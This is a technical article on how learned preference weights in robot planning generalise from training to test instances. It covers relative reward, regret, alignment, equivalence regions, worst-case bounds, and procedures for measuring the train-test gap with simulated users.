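# Comparing training and test reward to judge learned preference weights in planning and control

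## How preference weights are learned and scored

Preference-based reward learning infers what a particular person wants from a robot or other planning system. The system shows the person pairs of possible behaviours, the person picks the better one of each pair, and an algorithm estimates from these choices how much the person cares about qualities such as speed, comfort and safety. The system then plans with the estimated priorities. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) argued for comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better of two motions than to say how many points of reward a motion deserves, which they struggle to do, and because they also struggle to demonstrate the motion of an arm with many joints or an aggressive driving manoeuvre.

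Sadigh and colleagues also noted that the learned reward depends strongly on the environments and trajectories used in training. This matters because the person usually answers questions about one task, and the robot then uses the learned reward on others. Measuring how much the person loses on those later tasks requires a model of preferences, a way to learn them and a score.

### Instances, features, weights and planner

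A delivery robot might carry parcels from the mail room of an office building to people's desks. Its user wants short trips but also wants the robot to keep its distance from people. One delivery is an *instance*. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, define an instance by the robot's possible states and actions, its start, its set of goals and its constraints. A delivery to another desk is a new instance, and so is a delivery to the same desk on a day when visitors fill the lobby.

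A plan T is one complete route. *Features* are numbers that describe it, collected in a list φ(T). For this robot, let φ₁ be the minutes saved against a ten-minute limit and φ₂ the average distance in metres to the nearest person. Usually an expert in the task writes the features by hand, though Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, point out that a system can also learn them or get them from a language model. *Weights* say how much each feature counts, and the reward of a plan is the weighted sum:

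R(T, w) = w · φ(T) = w₁φ₁(T) + w₂φ₂(T) + … + wₙφₙ(T)

The *planner* takes an instance and some weights and returns the plan with the highest R. It returns the reference plan T* for the user's true weights w*, and a plan T̂, which may differ from T*, for the learned weights ŵ. Real planners only approximate the maximum. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, used a general-purpose numerical optimiser for a driving simulation. It sometimes returned a suboptimal path, so they checked each result against paths sampled in advance.

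Suppose the first delivery offers three routes, and the user's true weights are w* = (0.5, 0.5).

| Route | Minutes saved | Metres from people | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lobby | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Along the wall | 6 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Back corridor | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |

The reference plan is the wall route. Doubling both weights would double every reward without changing the ranking of plans, so only the direction of w matters for planning. Researchers therefore fix its size by convention. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) limits the vector to length one. In the delivery example, the two weights sum to one.

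### Learning from pairwise choices

The robot does not know w*. It shows the user the lobby route and the wall route, and the user picks the wall. If the user never makes mistakes, the wall route must have at least as much true reward as the lobby route, so w* · (φ(wall) − φ(lobby)) ≥ 0. The feature difference is (−2, 3), so 3w₂ ≥ 2w₁, and since the weights sum to one, w₁ is at most 0.6. Geometrically, the answer rules out all weights on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, leaving a half-space.

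Next the robot asks the user to choose between the wall and the back corridor. The user picks the wall again, which gives 4w₁ ≥ w₂, or w₁ ≥ 0.2. After k answers, the weights consistent with every answer lie in the overlap of k half-spaces, which Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) call the feasible set in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*. Here it runs from w₁ = 0.2 to w₁ = 0.6. If the robot initially treated all weights as equally likely, its estimate is the average over this set, ŵ = (0.4, 0.6).

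People do make mistakes, especially when two options are nearly as good as each other. The usual model of this is the Bradley–Terry or softmax rule, in which the probability of picking plan A over plan B is

exp R(A, w*) / (exp R(A, w*) + exp R(B, w*))

Under this rule, the user picks the wall over the lobby about 62% of the time, where the rewards differ by half a point, and the wall over the back corridor about 82% of the time, where they differ by one and a half points. The length of w does matter here, because longer weights increase the reward differences and make the answers more consistent. A cruder model gives every answer the same chance of being right. Wilde and colleagues used this model in their 2020 learner, with the chance set at 85%, while their simulated users followed the softmax rule.

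With noisy answers no weight is ever ruled out completely. The robot keeps a probability distribution over weights and updates it by Bayes' rule after each answer:

P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) · P(w)

The updated distribution is the *posterior*. After the user picks the wall over the lobby, the probability of the weights (0.9, 0.1), which favour the lobby, falls by a factor of about 4.5 relative to that of (0.3, 0.7). A few contrary answers could reverse this change. The posterior seldom has a simple formula, so programs represent it with random samples. The usual estimate ŵ is the posterior mean, as in the 2021 work of Wilde and colleagues and that of Merker and colleagues.

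Much of the research concerns which pair to show the user next. Sadigh and colleagues chose the pair expected to remove the most volume from the set of possible weights. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a question with two identical trajectories maximises this objective, even though the robot learns nothing from the answer. They proposed maximising the expected information gain instead, which favours questions whose answer the robot cannot predict but the user can give with confidence. Wilde and colleagues (2020) pick two plans, each the best under some plausible weights, such that choosing one when the other is right would be worst for the user.

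### Scoring an estimate

On a second delivery, the robot uses ŵ = (0.4, 0.6) to choose between two routes. The atrium route would save eight minutes and keep the robot two metres from people, while the outside route would save one minute and keep it seven metres away. The true rewards are 5.0 for the atrium and 4.0 for the outside. The learned weights give 4.4 and 4.6, so the robot takes the outside route, which is the wrong choice for this user.

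The literature uses several scores to evaluate learned weights. *Relative reward* is the true reward of the plan made with the learned weights, divided by the true reward of the reference plan on the same instance. *Regret* is how far the first reward falls below the second, as a difference or as a share of the second. *Alignment* is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weight vectors, so it doesn't involve plans.

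| Measure | Formula | First delivery | Second delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reward | R(T̂, w*) / R(T*, w*) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Absolute regret | R(T*, w*) − R(T̂, w*) | 0 | 1.0 |
| Relative regret | 1 − relative reward | 0 | 0.2 |
| Alignment | ŵ · w* / (‖ŵ‖ ‖w*‖) | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In the first three rows, the learned weights determine the plan, and only the true weights determine its score. This kind of ratio is meaningful only when the rewards have the same sign and a natural zero point.

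*Path error* is the same idea for planners that minimise a cost c instead of maximising a reward:

path error = c(T̂, w*) / c(T*, w*) − 1

If a route has a cost of 12 for the user and the best route has a cost of 10, the path error is 0.2. The meaning of "regret" varies across papers. Wilde and colleagues used it in 2020 for a ratio of costs, while the 2021 paper on scale feedback uses it for a difference of rewards.

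All of these measures require the true weights, though some others do not, such as how well the posterior predicts a user's answers to new questions. Relative reward, both regrets and path error also depend on the instance, because the planner has to produce plans for it. Alignment and related measures, such as the mean squared difference between the two sets of weights, do not depend on the instance. In the table, alignment stays at 0.98 while the robot goes from the best route to a poor one.

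### Why the users are simulated

Experimenters cannot observe a real person's true weights, w*, so they simulate users. They draw a weight vector at random for each user and generate that user's answers with a choice model such as the softmax rule. The learner receives only the answers, but the experimenter knows w* and can compute any score in the table. Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 users in 2019. For the scale-feedback paper, in which users move a slider to show how strongly they prefer one plan, Wilde and colleagues drew 71 sets of weights and gave each four slider habits, which made 284 runs per method.

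Randomly sampling users can produce strange preferences, such as a negative weight on a car's heading, which Wilde and colleagues remark can occur in their sampling and which means the simulated user prefers the car not to follow the road. A study can also combine real users with a known reward. Merker and colleagues told 12 participants what the task's objectives were, showed them three trajectories chosen under a fixed reward, and then asked for comparisons. Because the experimenters had set the reward, they could score the result against it. This score measures how well people convey a preference they were given, which is probably easier than working out their own.

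### From alignment to reward

The first measure was alignment, which Bıyık and colleagues adopted in 2019 from Sadigh's 2017 paper and averaged over 100 samples from the posterior on four simulated tasks. With real participants they had to judge behaviour instead, so they showed each person two trajectories, each optimised for the weights learned by one of two rival methods, and asked which fitted their preferences better.

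In 2020, Wilde and colleagues explicitly switched from alignment to path error, a measure they had first proposed in 2018. They argued that alignment ignores how sensitive the planner is to the weights, so a small angle between the learned and true weights can still produce a bad plan, and a larger angle can produce a perfect one. They also argued that alignment cannot serve as a test error because it has the same value on every instance, seen or unseen. The choice of measure also changed which algorithm looked better. In one of their experiments, a mobile robot crossed a space with 18 areas that a user had marked as desirable or undesirable for traffic. Their method and the information-gain method did equally badly when judged by the angle between weights. But when judged by path error, their method had converged in nearly all trials after five questions, while the information-gain method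 still had a mean error of about 0.15 after eight.

In 2021, Wilde and colleagues adapted path error to rewards, producing a measure called relative reward, and reported it alongside alignment. In their driving simulation, combining slider answers with information-gain questions gave an alignment of 0.86 and a relative reward of 1 after 20 questions, so the learned weights produced the best plan even though they were noticeably off. They acknowledge that relative reward describes only the scenarios in which it is computed, and that adding test scenarios to the training one reduces this limitation but doesn't remove it.

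Later work has mostly focused on behaviour. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) choose questions to learn the reward only up to differences that show in behaviour, and they let the designer define behaviour using trajectories from the environment where the robot will work. Merker and colleagues hold out a fifth of 50,000 trajectories for testing, use the posterior mean to select the top 20 from that fifth, and report the average true reward of those 20 as a share of the range of rewards in the test set. The test trajectories are new, but the scene around the robot stays the same, so this is a milder test than moving the robot to a different building.

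### The train-test gap

The instance on which the robot learned its weights is the training instance. A new instance with the same features is a test instance. The *train-test gap* is the difference in relative reward between them:

gap = relative reward (training) − relative reward (test)

For the delivery robot this is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. With the same weights, the user gets the best available route on the first delivery but loses a fifth of the achievable reward on the second. This is because the first delivery happened to offer no route on which the error in the weights mattered.

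The problem in this example is a *poor estimate*. True weights exist, but the learned weights differ from them enough to make plans worse on instances the robot will meet. More answers from the user can fix this. If the robot had asked one more question, whether the user preferred the lobby or the back corridor, the user would have picked the lobby. That answer would have narrowed the feasible set to the range from 0.4 to 0.6, and its average would have equaled the true weights, (0.5, 0.5).

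*Model misspecification* is an error in the assumed features, the form of the reward or the user's behaviour that more answers of the same kind cannot correct. Suppose the user also dislikes the robot making noise near meeting rooms, but no feature records noise. Then no pair of weights describes this user, and a thousand more comparisons would give only the best approximation possible with time and distance. The linear form can also be wrong, since an extra metre may matter a great deal at one metre from a person and hardly at all at seven. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if comparisons also state the strength of each preference, about one more comparison than there are features can, in principle, determine a linear reward. The paper also acknowledges that in practice one generally does not know whether the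 reward is linear.

The standard simulation hides this problem because the simulated user has the same features and the same linear reward as the learner. Any gap in such an experiment must come from the estimate or the planner, whereas a gap with a real customer could have another cause. Some experiments deliberately remove this match. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), for example, the learner fits a linear reward although the true one may be non-linear. In the slider study, Wilde and colleagues set the noise at 0.1 for simulated users but needed 0.35 for human ones, which they took as a sign that their model of the user may be inaccurate.

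The two faults can also overlap. Merker and colleagues consider a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee by demonstration but pays little attention to how close it comes to people. Distance is among the features and the person has a true weight for it, but the demonstrations are misleading about that weight, and more demonstrations from the same person may well be misleading in the same way. Across 20 simulated configurations, a learner that discarded the evidence on the neglected feature and asked comparison questions about it earned 13% more reward after five questions than a standard learner that kept the evidence. So whether an error counts as misspecification depends partly on what the robot can ask.

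## Why weights that work on one instance fail on another

The delivery robot chose the best route on its first trip despite having the wrong weights, because a planner only ranks plans against each other. A small change in the weights changes every route's score, but the robot takes the same route until another one scores better. On the first delivery, the wall route wins for any w₁ between 0.2 and 0.6, which includes both the learned 0.4 and the true 0.5. On the second delivery, the choice between the atrium and the outside route changes at w₁ = 5/12, about 0.42, which happens to lie between the learned weight and the true one.

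### Many weights, one plan

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, call two weight vectors equivalent if the same plan is optimal for both. The *equivalence region* of a weight vector is the set of all vectors equivalent to it. For a weighted sum of features, a plan T is optimal when it scores at least as well as every other plan T′ that the instance allows:

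w · (φ(T) − φ(T′)) ≥ 0 for every T′

Each of these inequalities rules out part of the weight space, just as a user's answer does, and the region is what remains. The region is convex, so the average of any two weight vectors in it is also in it. The inequalities depend only on the feature values of the available plans. If the goal or the obstacles change, the available plans change too, and the region's borders move.

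Relative reward depends on the learned weights only through the plan they produce. All estimates in one region produce the same plan, so they get the same score. In the region containing w*, that score is exactly 1, even for estimates right at the border. Training reward can therefore show that an estimate is in the right region, but not where in the region it is. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe the same property in terms of the reward function, which is linear in the user's true weights when the estimate is fixed but, for a discrete planner, piecewise constant in the estimate when the user is fixed.

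The regions of weights that produce the same plan can differ greatly in size. In the 2019 study by Wilde and colleagues, users drew rules on the map of an industrial site, such as areas to avoid, one-way roads and speed limits, and each rule had an unknown weight. The three specifications contained 26, 41 and 52 rules. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of rules, so Wilde and colleagues had to estimate the set of regions by sampling, and they note that the volumes differ drastically. Even an inaccurate estimate of the weights will probably fall inside a large region, so a perfect training score on such an instance is easy to get and is weak evidence about the weights.

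Some learners exploit this structure by not asking the user to distinguish between weights that give the same plan, since the answer doesn't matter for the task at hand. Wilde and colleagues chose questions to rule out whole regions, and 70% of trials converged on the right region within 30 questions, compared with 40% for a method that removed as much volume as possible from the weight space. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019) extended an error-free version of the approach to several tasks. In that version, the learner stops once all the weights that fit the answers lie in one region. They point out that it doesn't need w* itself, since any equivalent estimate will do. This is true for the task the questions were about, but the next task may depend on the answers to the skipped questions, which would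 have located w* inside the region.

### A worked example

Suppose two features score each plan from 0 to 1, one for speed (φ₁) and one for comfort (φ₂). The user cares more about comfort, with true weights w* = (0.3, 0.7). The training instance has three possible plans and the test instance has two.

| Instance | Plan | Speed | Comfort | True reward | Score with weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
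| Training | A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Training | B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Training | C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Test | D | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Test | E | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

The user first compares A with B and prefers A. The feature difference is (−0.1, 0.6), so 0.6w₂ ≥ 0.1w₁. Since the weights sum to one, this means w₁ ≤ 6/7. The user then prefers A to C. Here the difference is (0.6, −0.1), which gives w₁ ≥ 1/7. The learner has no other constraints, so it takes the midpoint of the range from 1/7 to 6/7, which gives ŵ = (0.5, 0.5).

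With these weights, the planner picks A on the training instance. A is also the reference plan, so the relative reward is 1. The two answers compared A with each of the other plans, so the range from 1/7 to 6/7 is A's entire equivalence region. A learner that works with regions would stop here, although a third question, comparing B with C, would narrow the range further.

On the test instance the learned weights put D ahead of E, by 0.50 to 0.45. The user would have wanted E. The relative reward is 0.34/0.59, or about 0.58, and the train-test gap is 0.42. D and E tie when

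0.9w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 0.1w₁ + 0.8w₂

which simplifies to 0.8w₁ = 0.7w₂, or w₁ = 7/15. This is about 0.47, near the middle of A's region. Of all the weights that fit the user's two answers, about 45% lead to E and 55% lead to D, and they all have a training reward of 1.

The weights fail on the test instance because A is nearly the fastest plan and nearly the most comfortable. It wins under almost any trade-off between speed and comfort, so the user's choice of A reveals little about which trade-off they would make. The test instance has no such compromise, only a fast plan and a comfortable one, so the right choice depends on the trade-off that training did not determine.

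A second estimate, (0.024, 0.976), gives speed almost no weight. It and (0.5, 0.5) lie about 22 degrees from w* on opposite sides, so both have an alignment of about 0.93. The second estimate selects C in training, for a relative reward of 0.72/0.83, or 0.87, and E in the test, for a relative reward of 1. An engineer who chose between the two estimates by training reward would pick (0.5, 0.5), which fails the test, and one who chose by alignment would have no reason to prefer either. The user preferred A to C, so error-free answers would have ruled out the second estimate, but noisy answers could produce it.

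Moving the learned w₁ from 0 to 1 takes the robot through every combination of plans:

| Learned w₁ | Training plan | Relative reward, training | Test plan | Relative reward, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | C | 0.87 | E | 1 | −0.13 |
| 0.14 to 0.47 | A | 1 | E | 1 | 0 |
| 0.47 to 0.86 | A | 1 | D | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Above 0.86 | B | 0.53 | D | 0.58 | −0.05 |

The gap is negative where the estimate does better on the test instance than on the training instance. In the last row, the gap is close to zero even though the robot plans badly on both instances.

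### Jumps when plans can vary continuously

A planner that chooses from a short list of plans will inevitably return the same plan over a range of weights. Even when a vehicle can bend its path by any amount, a small change in the weights can leave the path unchanged or alter it sharply. Wilde and Alonso-Mora explain this with a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side. One side is preferable in some respect, such as distance from people, but requires a detour. As the weight on a short path rises from zero, the robot shortens its detour until it follows the tightest path that the obstacle allows on that side. A range of higher weights then produces the same path, until the weight is high enough that the robot switches to the shorter side.

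A tiny error in the weights can make the robot choose the wrong route if the weights are close to the point where the best plan switches between the direct route and the detour, while even a large error may change nothing if they are far from it. That point depends on how much longer the detour is and how much it gains in other respects, so moving the goal by a few metres also moves the point.

While the robot is still tightening its curve, different weights give different paths, so there is no exact equivalence region. Even then, training reward does not distinguish well between good estimates. The true weights produce the highest true reward, and a smooth function is flat at its maximum, so a small error in the weights lowers the reward by an amount proportional to the square of the error. Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter, and two estimates of quite different quality can both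 score 0.99.

Flat stretches are more common in some problems than in others, and a standard driving simulation has many. In 2020, Wilde and colleagues sampled 3,000 weight vectors for this simulation and computed each one's weight error and path error, the extra cost to the user. The weight errors were spread evenly, but the path errors clustered at a few values, almost as if the car had only a handful of plans, even though its steering and speed could vary continuously.

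### Two estimates that swap places

Wilde and Alonso-Mora give a clear example using Dubins paths, which are the shortest routes for a vehicle that only drives forward and cannot turn more tightly than a given radius. They let the planner choose the radius within limits and gave it two features, path length and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. They squared jerk and summed it over the path to measure discomfort or risk, then negated both features so that a higher reward is better. In the example, the user weighs the two features equally, and two estimates of these weights err by the same amount in opposite directions.

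| Weights (length, jerk) | Alignment | Reward, instance 1 | Relative reward, instance 1 | Reward, instance 2 | Relative reward, instance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | −5.84 | 1 | −3.39 | 1 |
| Estimate (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | −5.92 | 0.98 | −3.56 | 0.95 |
| Estimate (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | −6.36 | 0.92 | −3.39 | 1 |

The rewards are negative, so the ratio is inverted, with the reference plan's reward as the numerator. The instances differ only in the location of the goal. The estimate (0.4, 0.6) is the better one on the first instance but the worse one on the second, so using the first instance to select an estimate would give the wrong choice for the second.

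The published table gives the last relative reward as ".1", which has to be a misprint for 1. The same row lists a reward of −3.39, identical to the reference plan's, and an absolute regret of 0. A relative reward of 0.1 would require a reward of about −34. On the second instance, the estimate therefore produced a path as good as the user's optimum, not the much worse path that the printed figure implies.

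With the correct figure, the example shows that a ranking can reverse, but not that the losses are large. The worst score in the table is 0.92, and the estimate whose score fell on the second instance lost only three percentage points. The worked example with plans A to E has a much bigger drop because it pairs an easy training instance with a test instance that offers no compromise.

### How bad the worst case is

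Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove two worst-case theorems. First, if an estimate's alignment is below 1, however close to 1, the difference in reward between the reference plan and the learned plan is unbounded. Second, given true weights, an estimate and a training instance on which the relative reward is between some δ < 1 and 1, there are test instances on which the relative reward has no tighter lower bound than 0.

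The practical meaning of these theorems depends on which quantities can vary. The first requires only that the size of the features can vary. Multiplying all the features of D and E by 1,000 raises the user's loss from 0.25 to 250, even though the planner with weights (0.5, 0.5) still picks D and the alignment is still 0.93. The loss therefore has no limit if the features have none. But if every feature runs from 0 to 1 and the weights sum to one, no plan can earn more than 1, so no loss can exceed 1. The relative reward is 0.58 both before and after the multiplication, so this theorem doesn't show what share of the reward a user can lose.

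The second theorem is about that share. It assumes an estimate that points in a different direction from w*, because an estimate proportional to w* produces the reference plan everywhere. Given such an estimate, a test instance with a relative reward of 0 always exists if features can be negative as well as positive. For example, an engineer who measures every plan against a default might subtract D's features from both test plans, so that D becomes (0, 0) and E becomes (−0.8, 0.7). Moving the zero point this way changes neither the planner's choice nor the user's loss of 0.25, but D now has a true reward of 0 and E has 0.25, so the relative reward drops from 0.58 to 0.

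Wilde and Alonso-Mora acknowledge that they did not work out which kinds of features would permit a tighter bound. One case is easy to settle. Suppose that no feature is ever negative and that all the weights, true and learned, are strictly positive. For each feature, divide the true weight by the learned one, w*ᵢ/ŵᵢ, and let m be the smallest of these ratios and M the largest. Then on every instance

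relative reward ≥ m/M

The proof is a chain of three inequalities:

w* · φ(T̂) ≥ m ŵ · φ(T̂) ≥ m ŵ · φ(T*) ≥ (m/M) w* · φ(T*)

The first step holds because each true weight is at least m times the learned one and no feature is negative. The second holds because T̂ is the planner's best plan for ŵ, so T* cannot score higher under those weights. The third holds because each learned weight is at least 1/M times the true one. Dividing both ends by the true reward of the reference plan, which must be positive, gives the bound. If an approximate planner guarantees only 90% of the best achievable score, for example, the bound is multiplied by 0.9.

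For ŵ = (0.5, 0.5) the ratios are 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, so m/M is about 0.43. The test instance with D and E came out at 0.58. No instance with non-negative features can go below m/M, but an instance can get arbitrarily close to it. For example, one plan could have a comfort of 1 and no speed, and the other no comfort and a speed just above 1. The learned weights narrowly favour the fast plan, which is worth about 0.3 to this user, over the comfortable one, which is worth 0.7.

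The estimate (0.024, 0.976) has the same alignment but a far worse guarantee. Its ratios are 12.5 and about 0.72, so m/M is 0.06. It did well on both instances in the example, with 0.87 and 1, but this user could lose 94% of the reward on an instance where speed is nearly all there is to gain. The bound depends on the error in the proportions between the weights, and a small weight can be wrong by a large factor without changing the alignment much.

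The same argument works for a planner that minimises costs, with the ratio inverted as in the Dubins example. Each Dubins estimate has ratios of 1.25 and 0.83, so its relative reward could not have fallen below two thirds for any goal position.

Under these conditions, relative reward can still be near zero, but only if the weights can vary along with the test instance. For example, if the user's weights are (0.01, 0.99) and the estimate is (0.0001, 0.9999), the alignment is 0.99995 and m/M, the lower limit on relative reward, is 0.01. Relative reward comes near that limit only when an instance offers a choice between a lot of the first feature, which the user barely values, and a minute amount of the second. The robot would then lose almost 99% of the achievable reward, but that reward was only 0.01. An estimate that sets a weight to exactly zero when the user's is positive has no guaranteed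 minimum relative reward.

The conditions rule out many real problems. Wilde and Alonso-Mora assume positive weights without loss of generality, because flipping the sign of a feature flips the sign of its weight. But flipping a non-negative feature makes it negative, so a user who likes speed and dislikes jerk has one feature of each sign unless someone adds a constant, as in the delivery robot example, where the feature was minutes saved against a ten-minute limit. Adding a constant changes the relative reward of every plan, so the bound applies to the new scale and is only as meaningful as the chosen zero point.

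Computing the bound also requires w*, which a real learner doesn't have, but a set of possible weights is enough for a weaker version. In the worked example, the user's two answers about plans A, B and C put w₁ between 1/7 and 6/7. For the midpoint estimate, m/M is lowest at the ends of this range, where it equals 1/6. If both answers are error-free, planning with the midpoint estimate therefore earns at least a sixth of the achievable reward on any instance with non-negative features.

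### Features that training never varies

In the worked example, speed and comfort both varied between the training plans, so the answers gave some information about each. Training does not always give information about every feature. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) contains an extreme case called Lavaland, a grid world with four types of terrain: target, grass, dirt and lava. The robot should reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. Its designer writes a reward that works well in a training world without lava, but the robot then has to act in a test world with lava.

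No path in the training world contains lava, so the weight on lava is always multiplied by zero. A robot with a strong aversion to lava and a robot with a strong attraction to it take the same path and earn the same reward. The equivalence region is therefore unbounded along the lava axis. The bound from the previous section does not help, because training does not constrain the ratio for this weight. In two of the study's four set-ups, the robot has a lava feature. In the other two, the designer has not built one, and the problem is model misspecification, because no weight on the existing features can represent lava.

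A learner that asks the user to compare plans would do no better than the designer in Lavaland, who writes the reward by hand. If all the plans it can show have the same value of a feature, the feature cancels out of every comparison. Unless its prior ties that feature's weight to others it did learn about, a Bayesian learner ends with the same belief about the weight that it started with. The estimate may then look as precise as the other weights, even though the user's answers didn't affect it.

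Two features can also vary in a fixed ratio, which makes it impossible to learn their weights separately. Suppose that on the training delivery every extra metre of distance from people adds exactly two minutes. All feature differences are then multiples of (−2, 1), so we can learn only whether w₂ is larger than 2w₁ from the user's answers. If the answers are noisy, the rate of mistakes also gives some information about the size of w₂ − 2w₁, but not about either weight separately. In a building where each extra metre adds half a minute, the best route depends on a different combination, w₂ − 0.5w₁.

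*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general theorem. Suppose two environments have the same features and the same true weights, and the learner gets unlimited error-free feedback of any kind in the first. If the feature differences between possible plans in the first environment do not span every direction spanned by the differences from both environments together, then some wrong weight vector fits all the feedback from the first environment but conflicts with feedback from the second.

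Weights that work in one environment can fail in a second if plans there differ in a direction that the training differences do not span. Some vector v is then orthogonal to every training difference but not to every difference in the second environment. Adding any multiple of v to w* leaves every training comparison unchanged, so the learner cannot detect the change. In the second environment, the same change shifts the comparison between at least two plans, and a large enough multiple reverses it. Asking more questions about the first environment cannot fix this, whereas in the worked example it could narrow the range.

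The size of the train-test gap can depend on which of two environments is used for training, even if the user, the features and the learning method are the same. Larian and colleagues compare two small grid worlds of white and grey cells with different layouts and goal positions. Every weight vector consistent with optimal behaviour in the first layout is also consistent with it in the second, but not the other way round. A robot that learned in the first layout can therefore move to the second without trouble, while one that learned in the second may fail in the first. They found the same dependence on layout across 200 random grids.

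### Features tied to one place

Whether a weight matters in an instance depends partly on the type of feature it applies to. Wilde and colleagues (2020) distinguish between global and local features. A car's speed, lane position and distance from another vehicle are global features, because every drive has a value for each and most drives involve some trade-off between them. A local feature describes whether, or how far, the robot travels through one part of the map. The 18 marked areas in their mobile-robot experiment were local features.

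With local features, a trip provides information only about the areas that its plausible routes pass through. If the robot learns on a trip from the loading dock to the assembly line, the weight of an area near the canteen doesn't affect any sensible route, so every value of that weight lies in the same equivalence region. The next trip may go right past the canteen. In the 2020 experiment, training error predicted test error fairly well for the car but not at all for this robot, which Wilde and colleagues attributed to the robot's local features.

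A weight estimate that is precise enough for one trip may not be for another, even when both trips pass through the same area. Wilde and colleagues express each weight as the time saving for which the user would accept a violation of the rule. Suppose a shortcut through the area would save 20 seconds and the user refuses it. The weight must then be at least 20 seconds, which is enough to plan the current trip. On another trip, the same shortcut may save 60 seconds. The robot should take it if the weight is 40 seconds and avoid it if the weight is 90, but the user's answer is consistent with both values.

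How the weights fail on a new instance depends on what the learner assumes about areas its queries haven't covered. In the industrial system, the initial specification assumes that no rule may be broken, so a robot on an unfamiliar trip is more likely to make a needless detour than to drive where the user doesn't want it. A learner that started from average weights would make both kinds of mistake.

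Answers from different trips can be combined because each one restricts the same list of weights. Wilde and colleagues keep only the weights that fit the answers from every trip. An answer about one trip can therefore rule out routes for another that the user has never seen, which they call passive learning. This works to the extent that the trips share areas, and it requires those areas to stay the same. A weight for the canteen corridor of one building has no counterpart in the next building, whereas a weight on speed or distance from people at least keeps its meaning there.

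## How to measure the gap

The gap of 0.42 in the example with plans A to E comes from one user, one estimate and one test instance. A different user, or a slightly different pair of test plans, could have produced a gap of zero. Measuring how well a learning method generalizes to new instances requires many users and many instances, and how the experimenter chooses them can affect the result as much as the method does.

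### The procedure

With a simulated user, whose true weights the experimenter knows, the measurement goes as follows.

1. Fix the features and their units, the planner, and the rule by which the simulated user answers.
2. Draw the user's true weights w*.
3. Let the learner question this user about the training instance only.
4. Freeze the estimate ŵ, so that nothing on a test instance can change it.
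5. On the training instance and on every test instance, run the planner once with ŵ and once with w*.
6. Score both plans with w* and compute the relative reward.
7. Subtract each test score from the training score, and keep the results for every instance.
8. Repeat with new users and with other instances in the training role.

An experimenter can easily score plans with the learned weights ŵ by mistake. In the example, ŵ gives D a score of 0.50 and E 0.45, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the robot had beaten the reference plan. It is just as important to freeze the estimate before testing. An engineer who tries ten estimates on the test instances and keeps the best one has used those instances for training, and needs new ones to measure the gap.

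The last step is there because the gap depends on where the robot learned. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) trained a simulated delivery robot on one of four grid maps with different terrain and tested it on the other three. They saw similar results when they trained it on other maps, but published the figures for only one training map.

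Some experiments compare training and test scores without running a learner. Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew 100 random weight vectors and treated each as a possible estimate of a given user's weights. This shows how the two scores relate without favouring any learning method. But many random estimates are far worse than what a learner would have after twenty questions, so these gaps don't predict what a particular method would produce.

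One way to score a posterior is to plan with its mean. The other is to sample weights from it, plan with each sample and average the scores. Tung and colleagues used the second method, and *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) does the same with absolute regret. The two scores can differ a lot. In the example, planning with the midpoint gives a test score of 0.58, which is what the user gets if the robot plans with the mean. Averaging over all the weights that fit the user's answers gives 0.77, because 45% of them lead to the right plan.

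### Choosing the test instances

Random test instances come from the distribution of jobs that the robot will do, such as a month of delivery requests. Only random instances support a statement about how often the robot fails. If a failure occurs on a share p of all instances, the chance that n independent instances all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, n must be at least

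log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

| Share of instances with the failure | Random instances needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Five random instances would catch the 10% failure only 41% of the time.

Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, proved a version of this rule for continuous scores. Applied to relative reward, it gives 95% confidence after 29 random instances that at most a tenth of all instances would score below the lowest score seen. The number of instances needed doesn't depend on how complicated the robot or its surroundings are. They tested the rule on simulated groups of three and six robots, using 500 random runs to set a lower limit on the score. At most 2.75% of runs should fall below that limit, and in 50 repetitions for each group size, no more than 1.5% ever did.

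The rule requires independent draws, and many scores can come from only a few draws. For their 2020 driving experiment, Wilde and colleagues simulated 40 users with 200 estimates each and tested every estimate on the same five scenes, which produced 40,000 test scores from only five scenes. An experimenter making a claim about one finished robot should hold its weights fixed and draw new instances. If the claim is about a learning method, each draw should include a new user as well as a new instance.

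Observing a failure once also gives little information about how often it occurs. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per system, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In simulation, running both learners on the same users and instances usually lowers this number, because the experimenter can compare their results in pairs.

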